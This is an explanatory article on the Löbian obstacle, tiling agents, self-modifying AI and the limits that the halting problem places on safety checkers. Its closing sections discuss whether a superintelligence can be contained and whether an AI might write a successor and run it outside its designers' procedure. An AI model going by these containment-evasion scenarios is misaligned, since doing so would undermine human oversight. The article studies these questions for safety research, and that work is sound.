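Designers can use Gödel's trick for self-reference to write a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema. Löb's theorem then applies to every sentence, so the theory proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares show that their agent could then prove that every possible action is at least as good as its fallback. In the register example, the agent could prove that writing 3 and 5 and losing $1,000 is at least as good as doing nothing.

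So the choice is between a parent that can approve any successor, including a disastrous one, and a parent that cannot approve a successor exactly like itself. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the second parent can't even justify staying as it is, because its later self counts as part of its surroundings. Running the same program tomorrow therefore needs the same kind of proof as replacing it with a new one.

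The parent can still accept individual proofs. If the successor sends it a proof that 2 and 6 are right, the parent can check each line and reach the same conclusion, because the proof uses the parent's own axioms and rules. But it can't accept in advance all the proofs the successor might find. Checking each one as it arrived would require the parent to supervise the successor permanently, and a much faster successor would spend most of its time waiting for permission.

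### A chain that runs out

Löb's theorem leaves room for a parent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Start with a theory *T*₀, such as Peano arithmetic, and build a tower:

- *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the soundness schema for *T*₀,
- *T*₂ is *T*₁ plus the soundness schema for *T*₁,

and so on. An agent that uses *T*₂ has line 3 as an axiom when its successor uses *T*₁, so the five-line argument works. When that successor builds one of its own, it can approve an agent that uses *T*₀. The agent that uses *T*₀ can't approve anything by this method.

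Fallenstein and Soares take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as *T*₀ and start their agent at *T*₇. The agent and its descendants can then rewrite themselves seven times in total. They note that every theory in the tower is consistent under the assumption mathematicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent. The theories are therefore fairly safe to rely on, but the agent can only move to lower ones.

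The same limitation applies to real proof-checking software. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) added a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" to HOL4, a program for building and checking proofs. Because HOL4's logic cannot prove itself consistent, they had to add the assumption that a sufficiently large collection of objects exists.

A designer might try to get round the limit by starting above all the finite levels. These higher levels can be numbered with ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω + ω comes after all of those.

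Let *T*_ω contain the axioms of every *T*ₙ with a finite *n*. An agent that uses *T*_ω can prove the soundness schema for any finite level, but it has to choose one for its successor. If it chooses *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, the chain has a million rewrites left. It can't give its successor *T*_ω, because that is the agent's own theory.

Starting at a higher ordinal only lets an agent put off deciding how long its chain will be. An agent at ω + 3 can have a successor at ω + 2, followed by one at ω + 1 and one at ω, but the next must be at a finite level. An agent at ω + ω must give its successor a lower level, such as ω + 50, and after at most 50 more steps the chain is at ω or lower. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so no starting point gives an endless chain.

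Whether this matters in practice is less obvious. Yudkowsky's example of self-improvement involved a billion modifications, and a designer could start an agent at level one billion, or at a level with a hundred digits, so that it would not run out of levels in any realistic series of rewrites. But the method requires every successor to be weaker than its parent in mathematics, even though it is supposed to improve in every other way. It also does not achieve the tiling that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, in which an agent approves successors of its own design, which approve theirs, and so on indefinitely.

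### What a weaker theory cannot prove

Goodstein sequences, which the English mathematician Reuben Goodstein described in 1944, are a famous example of this loss of strength. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written using powers of 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is written using powers of 3, then changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after it, and so on.

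Starting from 3, the sequence soon ends:

3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

Starting from 4, which is 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, so the next step gives 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The sequence continues

4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, …

and keeps growing for an extraordinarily long time. It does eventually come back down to 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

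Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. His proof replaces the changing base with ω at every step, which turns the sequence of numbers into a sequence of ordinals. These ordinals decrease at every step, even when the numbers grow. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence has to end, and the chain of successors cannot continue forever for the same reason.

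In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which is the claim that every Goodstein sequence ends. Yet Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number ends. It can even prove that there is such a proof within Peano arithmetic for every starting number.

The next theory up can. Let *T*₀ be Peano arithmetic and let φ(*n*) be "the sequence that starts from *n* reaches 0". *T*₀ proves this statement:

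for every *n*, *T*₀ proves φ(*n*).

*T*₁ has all the axioms of *T*₀, so it proves this too. It also has the soundness schema for *T*₀, including this instance:

for every *n*, if *T*₀ proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*).

*T*₁ therefore proves that every Goodstein sequence ends, and the only addition required is the statement about *T*₀ that *T*₀ cannot prove.

Suppose instead that an agent earns the $20 by installing a program that always finishes, whatever number a user types in, but loses $1,000 if some number would make it run for ever. The program follows the Goodstein sequence from the user's number until it reaches 0. A parent that uses *T*₁ can prove that the program always finishes, so it installs the program and collects the $20. Its successor uses *T*₀ and can't find a proof however fast it searches, so it doesn't install the program.

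Few real engineering problems depend on Goodstein's theorem, and it would be harder still to find one that can be solved in *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ but not in *T*₉₉₉₉₉₉. The example shows that there is a loss at the bottom of the tower, but it doesn't show that the loss would ever matter in practice.

### How far the obstacle reaches

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the obstacle would stop anyone from building a self-improving AI. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who managed to build a Friendly AI would by then have got past it, perhaps as a side effect of other work. He said it was "neither obvious nor certain" that studying the obstacle would bring Friendly AI closer.

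The theorem blocks only one general argument, the step from "my successor proves it" to "it is true" when both agents use the same theory. A parent may have other evidence about a particular successor. In the world of the registers, the designers could have the successor add and multiply its two numbers before writing them, and the parent could verify this short code without assuming anything about whether *T* is sound. This works because a computer can check whether an action meets the goal before anybody takes it. It wouldn't work for a goal such as keeping a power station safe for 50 years.

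The obstacle can arise even when the successor is a simple program that the parent understands completely. It is separate from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for how programs behave.

Miëtek Bak objected to a different assumption in *On the Löbian obstacle*, which criticizes MIRI's papers for considering only theories at least as strong as Peano arithmetic without explaining why. Some weaker theories can prove their own consistency, including a family devised by the logician Dan Willard. Bak proposed building agents on programming languages in which every calculation is certain to finish, and hoped to find a practical one that could prove its own consistency.

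The criticism of MIRI's explanations seems justified, but the proposal has its own drawback. Willard's theories avoid Gödel's theorem by giving up some ordinary arithmetic, such as the ability to prove that any two numbers have a product. An agent using such a theory would lose mathematical strength at the start, whereas with the tower it would lose a little with each successor. Bak listed candidate languages without showing that any met all the conditions, and was not sure that a proof of consistency was necessary.

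A more basic doubt is whether real AI systems will reason by formal proof at all. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They expect a self-improving AI to use something like it whenever it needs very high confidence about its successor's code. That is a guess about future designs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine already rewrites itself using test scores instead of proofs. This avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem but doesn't provide high confidence.

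They also suspect that an agent that didn't use proofs would have the same trouble. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button, doesn't mind when, and can press it or wait at each moment. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning is just as convincing at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. It requires only that the agent trust its later self's reasoning as much as its own. Löb's theorem protects an agent that uses ZFC from this mistake by preventing it from completing the argument, so it presses the button now.

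Most existing software doesn't face this problem because it doesn't model its own future reasoning. Pressing a key changes a pocket calculator's memory, but the calculator doesn't have to approve the change. One reader of the 2013 draft expected sophisticated agents to be different. Such an agent might look something up because it expects the answer to improve its decision, and that expectation is a judgement about its own future reasoning.

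By 2025, work on tiling had moved towards agents that weigh probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents of this kind. But Armstrong did not show that they could tile, and an agent that avoids this obstacle can still lack a good reason to trust its successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out that the theorem applies to people too. If a mathematician put all her reasoning into one formal theory and proved in it that everything she would ever prove was true, her theory would be inconsistent. Mathematicians still rely on Peano arithmetic, and most who think about *T*₁ accept it, without first formalizing everything they are willing to believe. Their informal confidence has served them well, but the parent in the register world can act only on a proof.

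## Ways around the Löbian obstacle and what they cost

When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013, they also set out four things that a full solution would have to achieve.

1. Trust should never run out. An agent should be able to approve a successor, which can approve its own successor, and so on for ever.
2. The agent's beliefs about general statements should be coherent. If it accepts that 0 is safe, that 1 is safe, and the same for every other number, it shouldn't deny that all numbers are safe.
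3. The agent should trust its own program. If it reads its own source code, it should be able to rely on the conclusions that this code will reach.
4. The agent should trust an outside copy of its reasoning as much as its own. If an identical program in the next room proves something, the agent should be as sure of it as if it had found the proof itself.

The researchers judged that the methods they had at the time met only the first two requirements. Two of these methods let an agent approve an endless chain of successors, but one requires the agent to believe something false and the other limits what the agent can prove.

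### An endless chain of theories

In the tower of theories, each agent gives its successor a lower level, so the levels eventually run out. An obvious repair is to number the theories upwards, so that there is always a next one. U₀ is Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for U₁, U₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the schema for U₂, and so on. A designer can define all these theories at once with Gödel's trick for self-reference.

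Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. To see why, let *P* be the statement "every theory in the sequence proves a contradiction", and suppose that Peano arithmetic proves *P*.

1. Every U*ₙ* contains Peano arithmetic, so it also proves *P*. In particular, it proves that the next theory, U*ₙ*₊₁, proves a contradiction.
2. But U*ₙ* has the soundness schema for U*ₙ*₊₁, so it proves that U*ₙ*₊₁ does not prove a contradiction.
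3. So every U*ₙ* proves a contradiction, which means that *P* is true.

Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves "if Peano arithmetic proves *P*, then *P*". By Löb's theorem, it proves *P*. Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about numbers, so *P* is true, and agents using these theories could approve anything.

Herreshoff's version adds a condition. Call his theories W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. Each W*ₙ* is Peano arithmetic plus the following rule:

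if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever W*ₙ*₊₁ proves is true.

Testing any particular *n* takes only a calculation. An agent using W₅ tests the number 5, finds that it does not encode a contradiction, and trusts a successor that uses W₆. The successor tests 6 and trusts W₇. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every number passes, so the chain never ends even though each theory is weaker than the one before it.

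These theories avoid the collapse because the three-step argument needs each theory to prove that all the later ones trust their successors, and none of them can. That would require proving that every number will pass, which would amount to proving ZFC consistent. An agent using W₅ can still test as many individual numbers as it likes.

If Herreshoff's theories included the assumption that ZFC is consistent, they could prove that every number passes, and an argument much like the three steps above would lead to a contradiction. A theory can prove that an assumption is false when the assumption leads to a contradiction, so every one of Herreshoff's theories proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

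An agent using them will therefore find that every number it tests passes, yet still believe that some number fails. This fits badly with the second requirement. It never produces an outright contradiction as long as ZFC is consistent, but it can lead the agent into a bad decision. Suppose the earlier agent, which loses $1,000 if it installs a program that runs for ever, is offered one that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops when it finds one. If the agent uses W₀, it can prove that the search will end, so it installs the program and loses the money.

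In a more cautious version of the chain, each agent trusts its successor's proofs only for claims that a single counterexample could refute, such as "this reactor never goes above 300 degrees". This keeps every theory in the chain true, again assuming that ZFC is consistent. This limited trust is enough for an agent whose whole goal is to avoid something. But an agent in this chain can't rely on its successor's proof that a program will eventually finish, since no single observation could refute that claim.

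### Safe for κ steps

Benja Fallenstein found a different method, called parametric polymorphism. Programmers call a function polymorphic if it works on many types of input. Fallenstein's agent similarly looks for proofs that work for every value of κ, a number its theory leaves unspecified. The agent's goal is to keep the world safe for κ more steps.

The agent's theory has one unusual rule, which allows it to trust proofs in the same theory at a slight discount:

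if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

A parent can use this rule to approve a successor that has the same theory and the same goal.

1. The successor takes an action only after proving that the world will be safe for κ steps from that moment.
2. By the rule, the world will in fact be safe for at least κ − 1 steps from that moment.
3. The parent checks that its own step, which comes first, is safe.
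4. Together, these make κ safe steps, which is what the parent had to prove.

If κ is 0, there are no steps to keep safe, so there is nothing to prove. The argument satisfies the Vingean principle because the parent never has to predict what the successor will do. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and no agent needs a weaker proof system than its parent's.

The discount makes the rule sound for every κ, even though the rule looks close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids. If κ is 0, the rule implies nothing that could be false, so everything the theory proves is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the rule implies only that the theory's theorems are true for κ = 0, which we have just shown, so everything the theory proves is also true for κ = 1. The same step leads from 1 to 2, and so on through every whole number.

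Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that the world will stay safe for ever, since the agent's proof covers however many steps they choose. The agent can't draw this conclusion itself, because it would need to know that its theory is sound for every κ.

The discount also limits what the theory can prove. The theory can't rule out that κ is 0, and in that case the rule adds nothing, so the only new statements the rule lets it prove are ones that mention κ. An agent built on Peano arithmetic can prove that every Goodstein sequence ends if κ is greater than 0, but it can't prove this without the condition. It would therefore not install the program that follows these sequences, although mathematicians know that the program always finishes.

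Designers could start from ZFC, which proves Goodstein's theorem, and every successor would keep that strength. This is an advantage over the tower. But whatever theory they start from, the agent can't use its trust in that theory to learn new mathematics, as mathematicians do when they accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The method also fails to meet the fourth requirement. If the agent itself proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, it believes the plan is safe for κ steps. But if it knows only that an identical program has found such a proof, it can conclude only that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps.

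The goal must also split into a condition for each step, as keeping a reactor below 300 degrees does. Eventually curing a disease can't be split this way, because there is no particular step by which the agent must have done it. Fallenstein later used ordinals to extend the method to some goals of this kind, where the agent must eventually do something but can put off choosing a deadline.

### The agent that always waits

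Goals with no deadline bring back the procrastination paradox, in which an agent never presses a button because it keeps trusting its later self or a successor to press it.

Agents in Herreshoff's chain do this, and it is reasonable by the standards of their own theories. An agent using W₀ can prove that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. If *k* is the first such number, the agent using W*ₖ* would have no reason to trust its successor and would have to press the button itself. W₀ therefore implies that some agent will press the button by step *k*. But if ZFC is consistent, no such *k* exists.

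Fallenstein's agent presses the button straight away. Its goal is for someone to press the button within κ steps, and its proof must hold for every κ, including 0. If κ is 0, there is no time to wait, so the agent can't prove that waiting will achieve the goal.

The paradox affects goals that can fail without failing at any particular time. Having somebody press a button eventually is such a goal, because a thousand years without a press is still compatible with success. Setting a deadline of noon avoids the paradox, since the last agent before noon can see that handing over would be too late. The goal "never lose $1,000" is also unaffected, because any loss would happen at a definite moment.

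Numerical goals can contain the same trap. Suppose that pressing a button on day *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*, which is 0.5 on day 2 and 0.99 on day 100, and that never pressing it is worth 0. On any day, planning to press the button tomorrow looks better than pressing it now, so an agent that always does what looks better will never press it and will end up with 0. Designers can avoid this by making a very long delay worth almost the same as never pressing the button. But this rules out some goals that are easy to state in English, such as wanting a disease cured no matter how long it takes.

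### From proof to probability

The agents discussed so far treat their theorems as certain. An agent that deals in probabilities might escape the obstacle, since Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The proof of the theorem suggests why. It uses the rule that a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ together give a proof of ψ. The rule fails if we replace "proof" with "at least 99% confidence", because an agent that is 99% sure of "if φ then ψ" and 99% sure of φ might be only 98% sure of ψ. Its confidence could fall further with each step.

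Probability has its own problems with self-reference. Let *G* be the sentence "this agent gives *G* a probability below 50%". If the agent knows that it gives *G* a probability of 30%, it knows that *G* is true and should have given it 100%. If it knows that it gives *G* 70%, it knows that *G* is false and should have given it 0%.

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way around the obstacle by letting an agent know its own probabilities to any accuracy short of perfection. Such an agent gives *G* a probability of exactly 50%. It is certain that this probability is between 49.999% and 50.001%, but it can't tell whether it is slightly below 50%. The researchers proved that a consistent set of such probabilities exists. Demski and colleagues point out that no feasible computation could produce it, so a tiling theorem based on it would still be somewhat unrealistic.

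Jessica Taylor, Fallenstein and Christiano later developed reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let agents form probabilities about programs like themselves. Such an agent can look up the output of any program in advance, even one that consults the same oracle. The agent can easily trust a successor because it can look up the successor's every action, but this avoids the difficulty that the Vingean principle was meant to capture.

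Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, was a more realistic model of an agent that hasn't had time to work everything out. Such an agent should assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some digit of π nobody has calculated is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π, so the probability has to be 0 or 1.

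The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is bound to lose money overall. But a bookmaker who has calculated the answer to a mathematical question can also take money from someone who hasn't, and that doesn't make the loser irrational. Logical induction therefore treats probabilities as prices in a market, and requires only that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. An agent that meets this condition also comes to have sensible beliefs about its own beliefs, which a tiling theorem needs.

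### Committing in advance

An agent also needs a rule for turning its beliefs into decisions, and most standard rules don't tile. Demski and colleagues use a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to show why. Omega, who can predict people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, being the kind of person who pays is worth

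½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that follows a standard decision theory would refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it would pay. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself. This makes the theory a natural candidate for tiling, but *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* reported no known tiling theorem for it as of August 2024.

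Combining this theory with logical induction has proved difficult. An updateless agent judges every decision by its initial beliefs, but a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little reasoning yet. An updateless agent also has to consider every situation it might find itself in, and for an agent that learns by reasoning, a situation includes everything it believes at the time. At any moment, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only a finite number of sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any of those sentences, so the agent would have no probability for it.

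Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the size problem, but the poor initial beliefs are harder to fix. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to use what it learns by thinking as it would use ordinary evidence. Their example is a version of the puzzle in which the coin is biased and Omega first shows you some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay as long as the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet worked out how to make an agent treat its own calculations in this way. Demski and Martín Soto defined a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors, but it wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

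### The 2025 theorems

In March 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport published tiling theorems for simpler updateless agents that have no limit on their thinking time. They described their proofs as sketches. Each theorem gives conditions under which an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might still modify itself if it considers that as good as staying the same.

One theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning a complete table of what to do in every situation. It assumes a fair world, where results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. For example, a world that punishes agents for walking east is fair, because they can walk west, but one that punishes agents for being written in C++ is unfair. In a fair world, any policy that involves self-modification does exactly as well as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the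 agent has nothing to gain by modifying itself.

The proof is correct but not very informative, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. The agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later version of itself. Such an agent is also impossible to build at any useful scale. With two possible actions in each of 100 situations, it would have to compare 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰.

A more realistic agent makes each decision when it comes up, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability *r*, then the expected payoff in dollars is 10 × (1 − *r*) for green and 5*r* for red. Red looks better whenever *r* is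 above two-thirds, so an agent that strongly expects itself to press red can end up with $5 instead of $10.

The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent judges each action in that policy at least as good as what it would have done. This is enough to prove that the agent won't want to modify itself, but Demski and colleagues complain that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

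Their third theorem is an attempt to derive this trust from the agent's knowledge of how it makes decisions. In an invented example, an AI loads a delivery van in the morning and chooses a route in the evening. In the morning it could also rewrite itself to settle the evening's choice in advance. The table shows what each combination is worth.

| | Motorway | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 9 | 4 |
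| Light load | 7 | 6 |

The theorem makes five assumptions, which in this example come to the following.

- Each rewrite changes what the agent does in exactly one situation, and it can't install a further rewrite.
- The world is fair. Rewriting the evening rule to "motorway" is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it and taking the motorway anyway.
- If the agent leaves the route to an evening self that aims for the best combination in the table, it expects to do at least as well as that combination, which is worth 9.
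- The agent is sure that the route that looks best to its evening self is also the one that belongs to this best combination.
- The agent knows that its evening self will use the same decision rule, but it need not know which route the rule will choose.

No rewrite can be worth more than 9, because 9 is the highest number in the table. Leaving the evening self alone is already worth 9 by the last three assumptions. So the agent concludes, without working out the route, that it has no reason to interfere.

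This is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, but the third assumption is very strong because it requires the agent to know exactly how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues think this almost violates the Vingean principle.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its evening self will make a mistake and take the back road. Leaving the choice open is then worth

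0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5,

and rewriting the rule to "motorway" is worth 9. The agent now prefers the rewrite, and any real agent will have some doubts of this kind.

The limit on rewrites is severe too, since a new successor would differ from its parent in far more than one situation. Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to relax this limit a good deal, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience. If a rewrite changes an agent permanently, the agent never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences and can judge whether the rewrite was a good idea.

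### Trust that improves with practice

Some later work tries to do without perfect self-knowledge. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which builds on the third theorem, allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. In the van example, ε is 0.5. This error doesn't grow over the course of the proof, so the agent prefers the rewrite by at most ε. If the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error tends to zero.

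An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. Suppose it misjudges its later self on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In the first million rounds it makes 1,000 mistakes, or one in every 1,000 rounds. In the first trillion it makes a million, or one in every million rounds. This falling error rate is less reassuring if the agent is an AI that can rewrite its own goal, because one bad rewrite might be disastrous, and the theorem doesn't rule one out on any particular round.

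To guarantee the best result without special assumptions about the table, the agent must also keep trying every combination, though less and less often. In a fair world, it can test an irreversible rewrite without carrying it out, by acting as if it had made the change and seeing how well the new behaviour works. But it does have to drive a heavy load down the back road again and again. An AI can't learn in this way about actions that might destroy a city. The alternatives are to assume that the agent's choices in different situations are independent, or to settle for the best result within a limited set.

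All of this assumes that the agent and its modified version share one set of beliefs. If a successor learned separately, as a new AI built from scratch would, the proof would need a new argument about how one agent can value the other's choices.

Demski is still working on the problem. In *Coherent Care*, he writes that he has many ideas for his next tiling theorem but has struggled to narrow them down to an achievable step. He also keeps returning to the doubts of friends who aren't convinced by updateless decision theory.

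### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Defenders of the research take the obstacle seriously because a self-improving AI might make a very large number of changes to itself. Suppose a computer copy of a careful person's brain wants to become superintelligent without losing its values. It plans a billion small changes and judges each one by ordinary human reasoning. Either its values will drift, or it will realise that it can't be sure enough about each change and give up most of them. Formal proof is the only way these defenders know to get the necessary confidence, and an AI that relies on proof will have to deal with Löb's theorem.

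Sceptics reply that engineers already prove useful things about complicated programs by designing them to be easy to check. For instance, engineers can sort a program's possible states into a manageable number of groups, list every possible move between groups, and have a computer confirm that no move leads to a dangerous group. An AI could restrict itself to rewrites that it can analyse in this way. The sceptics haven't seen a realistic example where Löb's theorem is an obstacle. They suspect that MIRI started with a very naive method and, when it failed, tried to fix it with new logic although better methods were available.

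The reply works for a rewrite whose behaviour the AI can analyse. It works less well for a successor much cleverer than its parent, and for that successor's own successors. Nobody can examine the millionth AI in a chain before building the first. The natural argument for the millionth's safety is that its predecessor builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first. Sceptics who call an AI safe because it accepts only proved rewrites are assuming that its proofs are sound, which the AI itself can't prove.

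Ordinary inductive reasoning may fill this gap. People trust Peano arithmetic partly because mathematicians have used it for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and an AI could trust its own theory on the same grounds. It might put the chance that the theory is unsound at one in a million, and this doubt would not grow each time the AI rewrote itself, because every version would use the same theory. The AI could then use proofs for everything else. But a successor that reasons this way will also judge probabilities, and the AI that builds it has to decide whether to trust those judgements too. The 2025 theorems are an attempt to establish when it can.

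Another suggestion is to leave part of the system fixed. People would design a learning procedure that never changes, and the AI it produced could become very capable without rewriting the procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine was a small example, since its agents rewrote their own code but not the rules for choosing among them. If the part that judges changes stays the same, rewriting can't compound its errors, and there may be no need for an agent that approves successors of its own design.

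This is probably the best practical argument against making the obstacle central, but it depends on the AI staying inside the procedure. A learning procedure that nobody fully understands might produce an AI with its own plans for self-improvement, and that AI could write a successor and run it on another computer. Mathematical guarantees about the procedure's long-run results may be of little help, because they may apply only after far more training than anyone will do. Demski and colleagues therefore think it wise to study which safeguards an AI would want to keep, even if its designers believe they have ruled out self-modification. They also hope to apply tiling theorems to the question of when an AI would let people correct it or switch it off, though they say the theorems need much more work before they yield much practical advice.

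## Why no procedure can certify every safe program

The Löbian obstacle limits how far an agent can trust its own reasoning. A separate limit applies to checking programs, even for a checker that fully trusts its own reasoning. Suppose an AI writes programs, and a checker reads each one to decide whether it is safe to run. No checker can be right about every program, because a program's safety can depend on questions that no single method can answer in all cases.

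### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, but one that starts at ten and keeps adding 1 until it reaches zero doesn't. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

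Suppose a procedure *D* could always predict correctly whether a program would finish on a given input. Somebody could then write a program *G* that takes another program's code as its input and uses *D* to predict whether that program would finish when run on its own code. *G* loops for ever if *D* predicts that the program would finish, and stops otherwise. When *G* is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what *D* predicts. *D* is therefore wrong about *G*, so a procedure that is always correct cannot exist.

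Anyone can confirm that a program finishes by running it until it does. But a program still running after a year might finish the next day, and no general method can confirm that a program will never finish. If such a method existed, people could apply it to any program while running that program, and would eventually learn whether the program finishes.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to other kinds of behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. This is Rice's theorem, and it doesn't apply to properties of the code itself. A checker can count the lines in any program, but it can't always determine whether the program will ever print the word "hello".

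### A puzzle and a safe

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to safety with an example in which the only forbidden action is opening a safe. Take any program and call it the puzzle. Then write a new program with two instructions:

1. Simulate the puzzle until it finishes.
2. Open the safe.

If the puzzle never finishes, the new program never reaches the second instruction, so it is safe. If the puzzle finishes, the program opens the safe, so it is unsafe. A checker that was right about every program of this kind would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so there is no such checker.

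The puzzle can be a famous one, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. A short program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it ever found an exception. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no exception, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle ran the Goldbach program for a million steps, and it tested every even number up to about two million without opening the safe. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001. Testing can therefore catch some unsafe programs, but it can't show that the Goldbach program is safe.

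Somebody may prove Goldbach's conjecture one day, and a checker that accepts proofs could then approve the program. The halting problem rules out a single method that works for all such puzzles, but it doesn't make any particular one unsolvable.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same argument to AI. They described a program that runs an arbitrary program and, if that program halts, calls a routine named HarmHumans. Any procedure that could always predict whether the combined program would harm people would also solve the halting problem. They then assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and concluded that no procedure could always stop it when it would cause harm and otherwise let it act.

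The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the paper's proof is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI cannot be contained, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

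Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. A superintelligence that can run any program is a single program, but predicting what it will do may require predicting every program it could run. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This restriction might make the AI less useful, since much of its usefulness could come from writing and running new code.

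The restriction may not be necessary. The seL4 kernel runs whatever programs its users install, and its developers can still prove that it keeps those programs out of each other's memory, because it blocks any such attempt by any program. Likewise, an AI that can simulate any program doesn't have to carry out every action the program calls for. So the ability to run arbitrary programs doesn't by itself make an AI impossible to contain.

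Alfonseca and colleagues also wrote that verifying restricted classes of programs could not help contain a superintelligence, because problems such as epidemics and climate change are too complex for the available techniques. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the halting problem.

### What a checker can confirm

Pérez-Acle asked what a checker could achieve if it had to support every decision with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. If a program opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes to do so, which anyone can confirm by running the program for that long. A checker can therefore catch every unsafe program eventually, but it can't have a certificate for every safe one, because those certificates would reveal which puzzles never finish.

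Some other rules are harder still to check.

| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets you hold | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

A checker comparing two reports line by line can't confirm that they are the same, because they may differ on the next line. It can't always confirm that they are different either, because a report that seems to have stopped early may just be slow. Checking whether every customer gets an answer is hard for the same reasons. The next customer may never get one, even if a thousand others have, and someone who has waited a year may still get one tomorrow.

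Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can confirm only what a finite record of a program's visible behaviour can establish. He therefore recommends rules that require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. A checker can confirm that a program has done this, but the program might still do something forbidden afterwards, such as opening a safe. Most fears about AI concern things it must never do, and compliance with prohibitions is hard to confirm.

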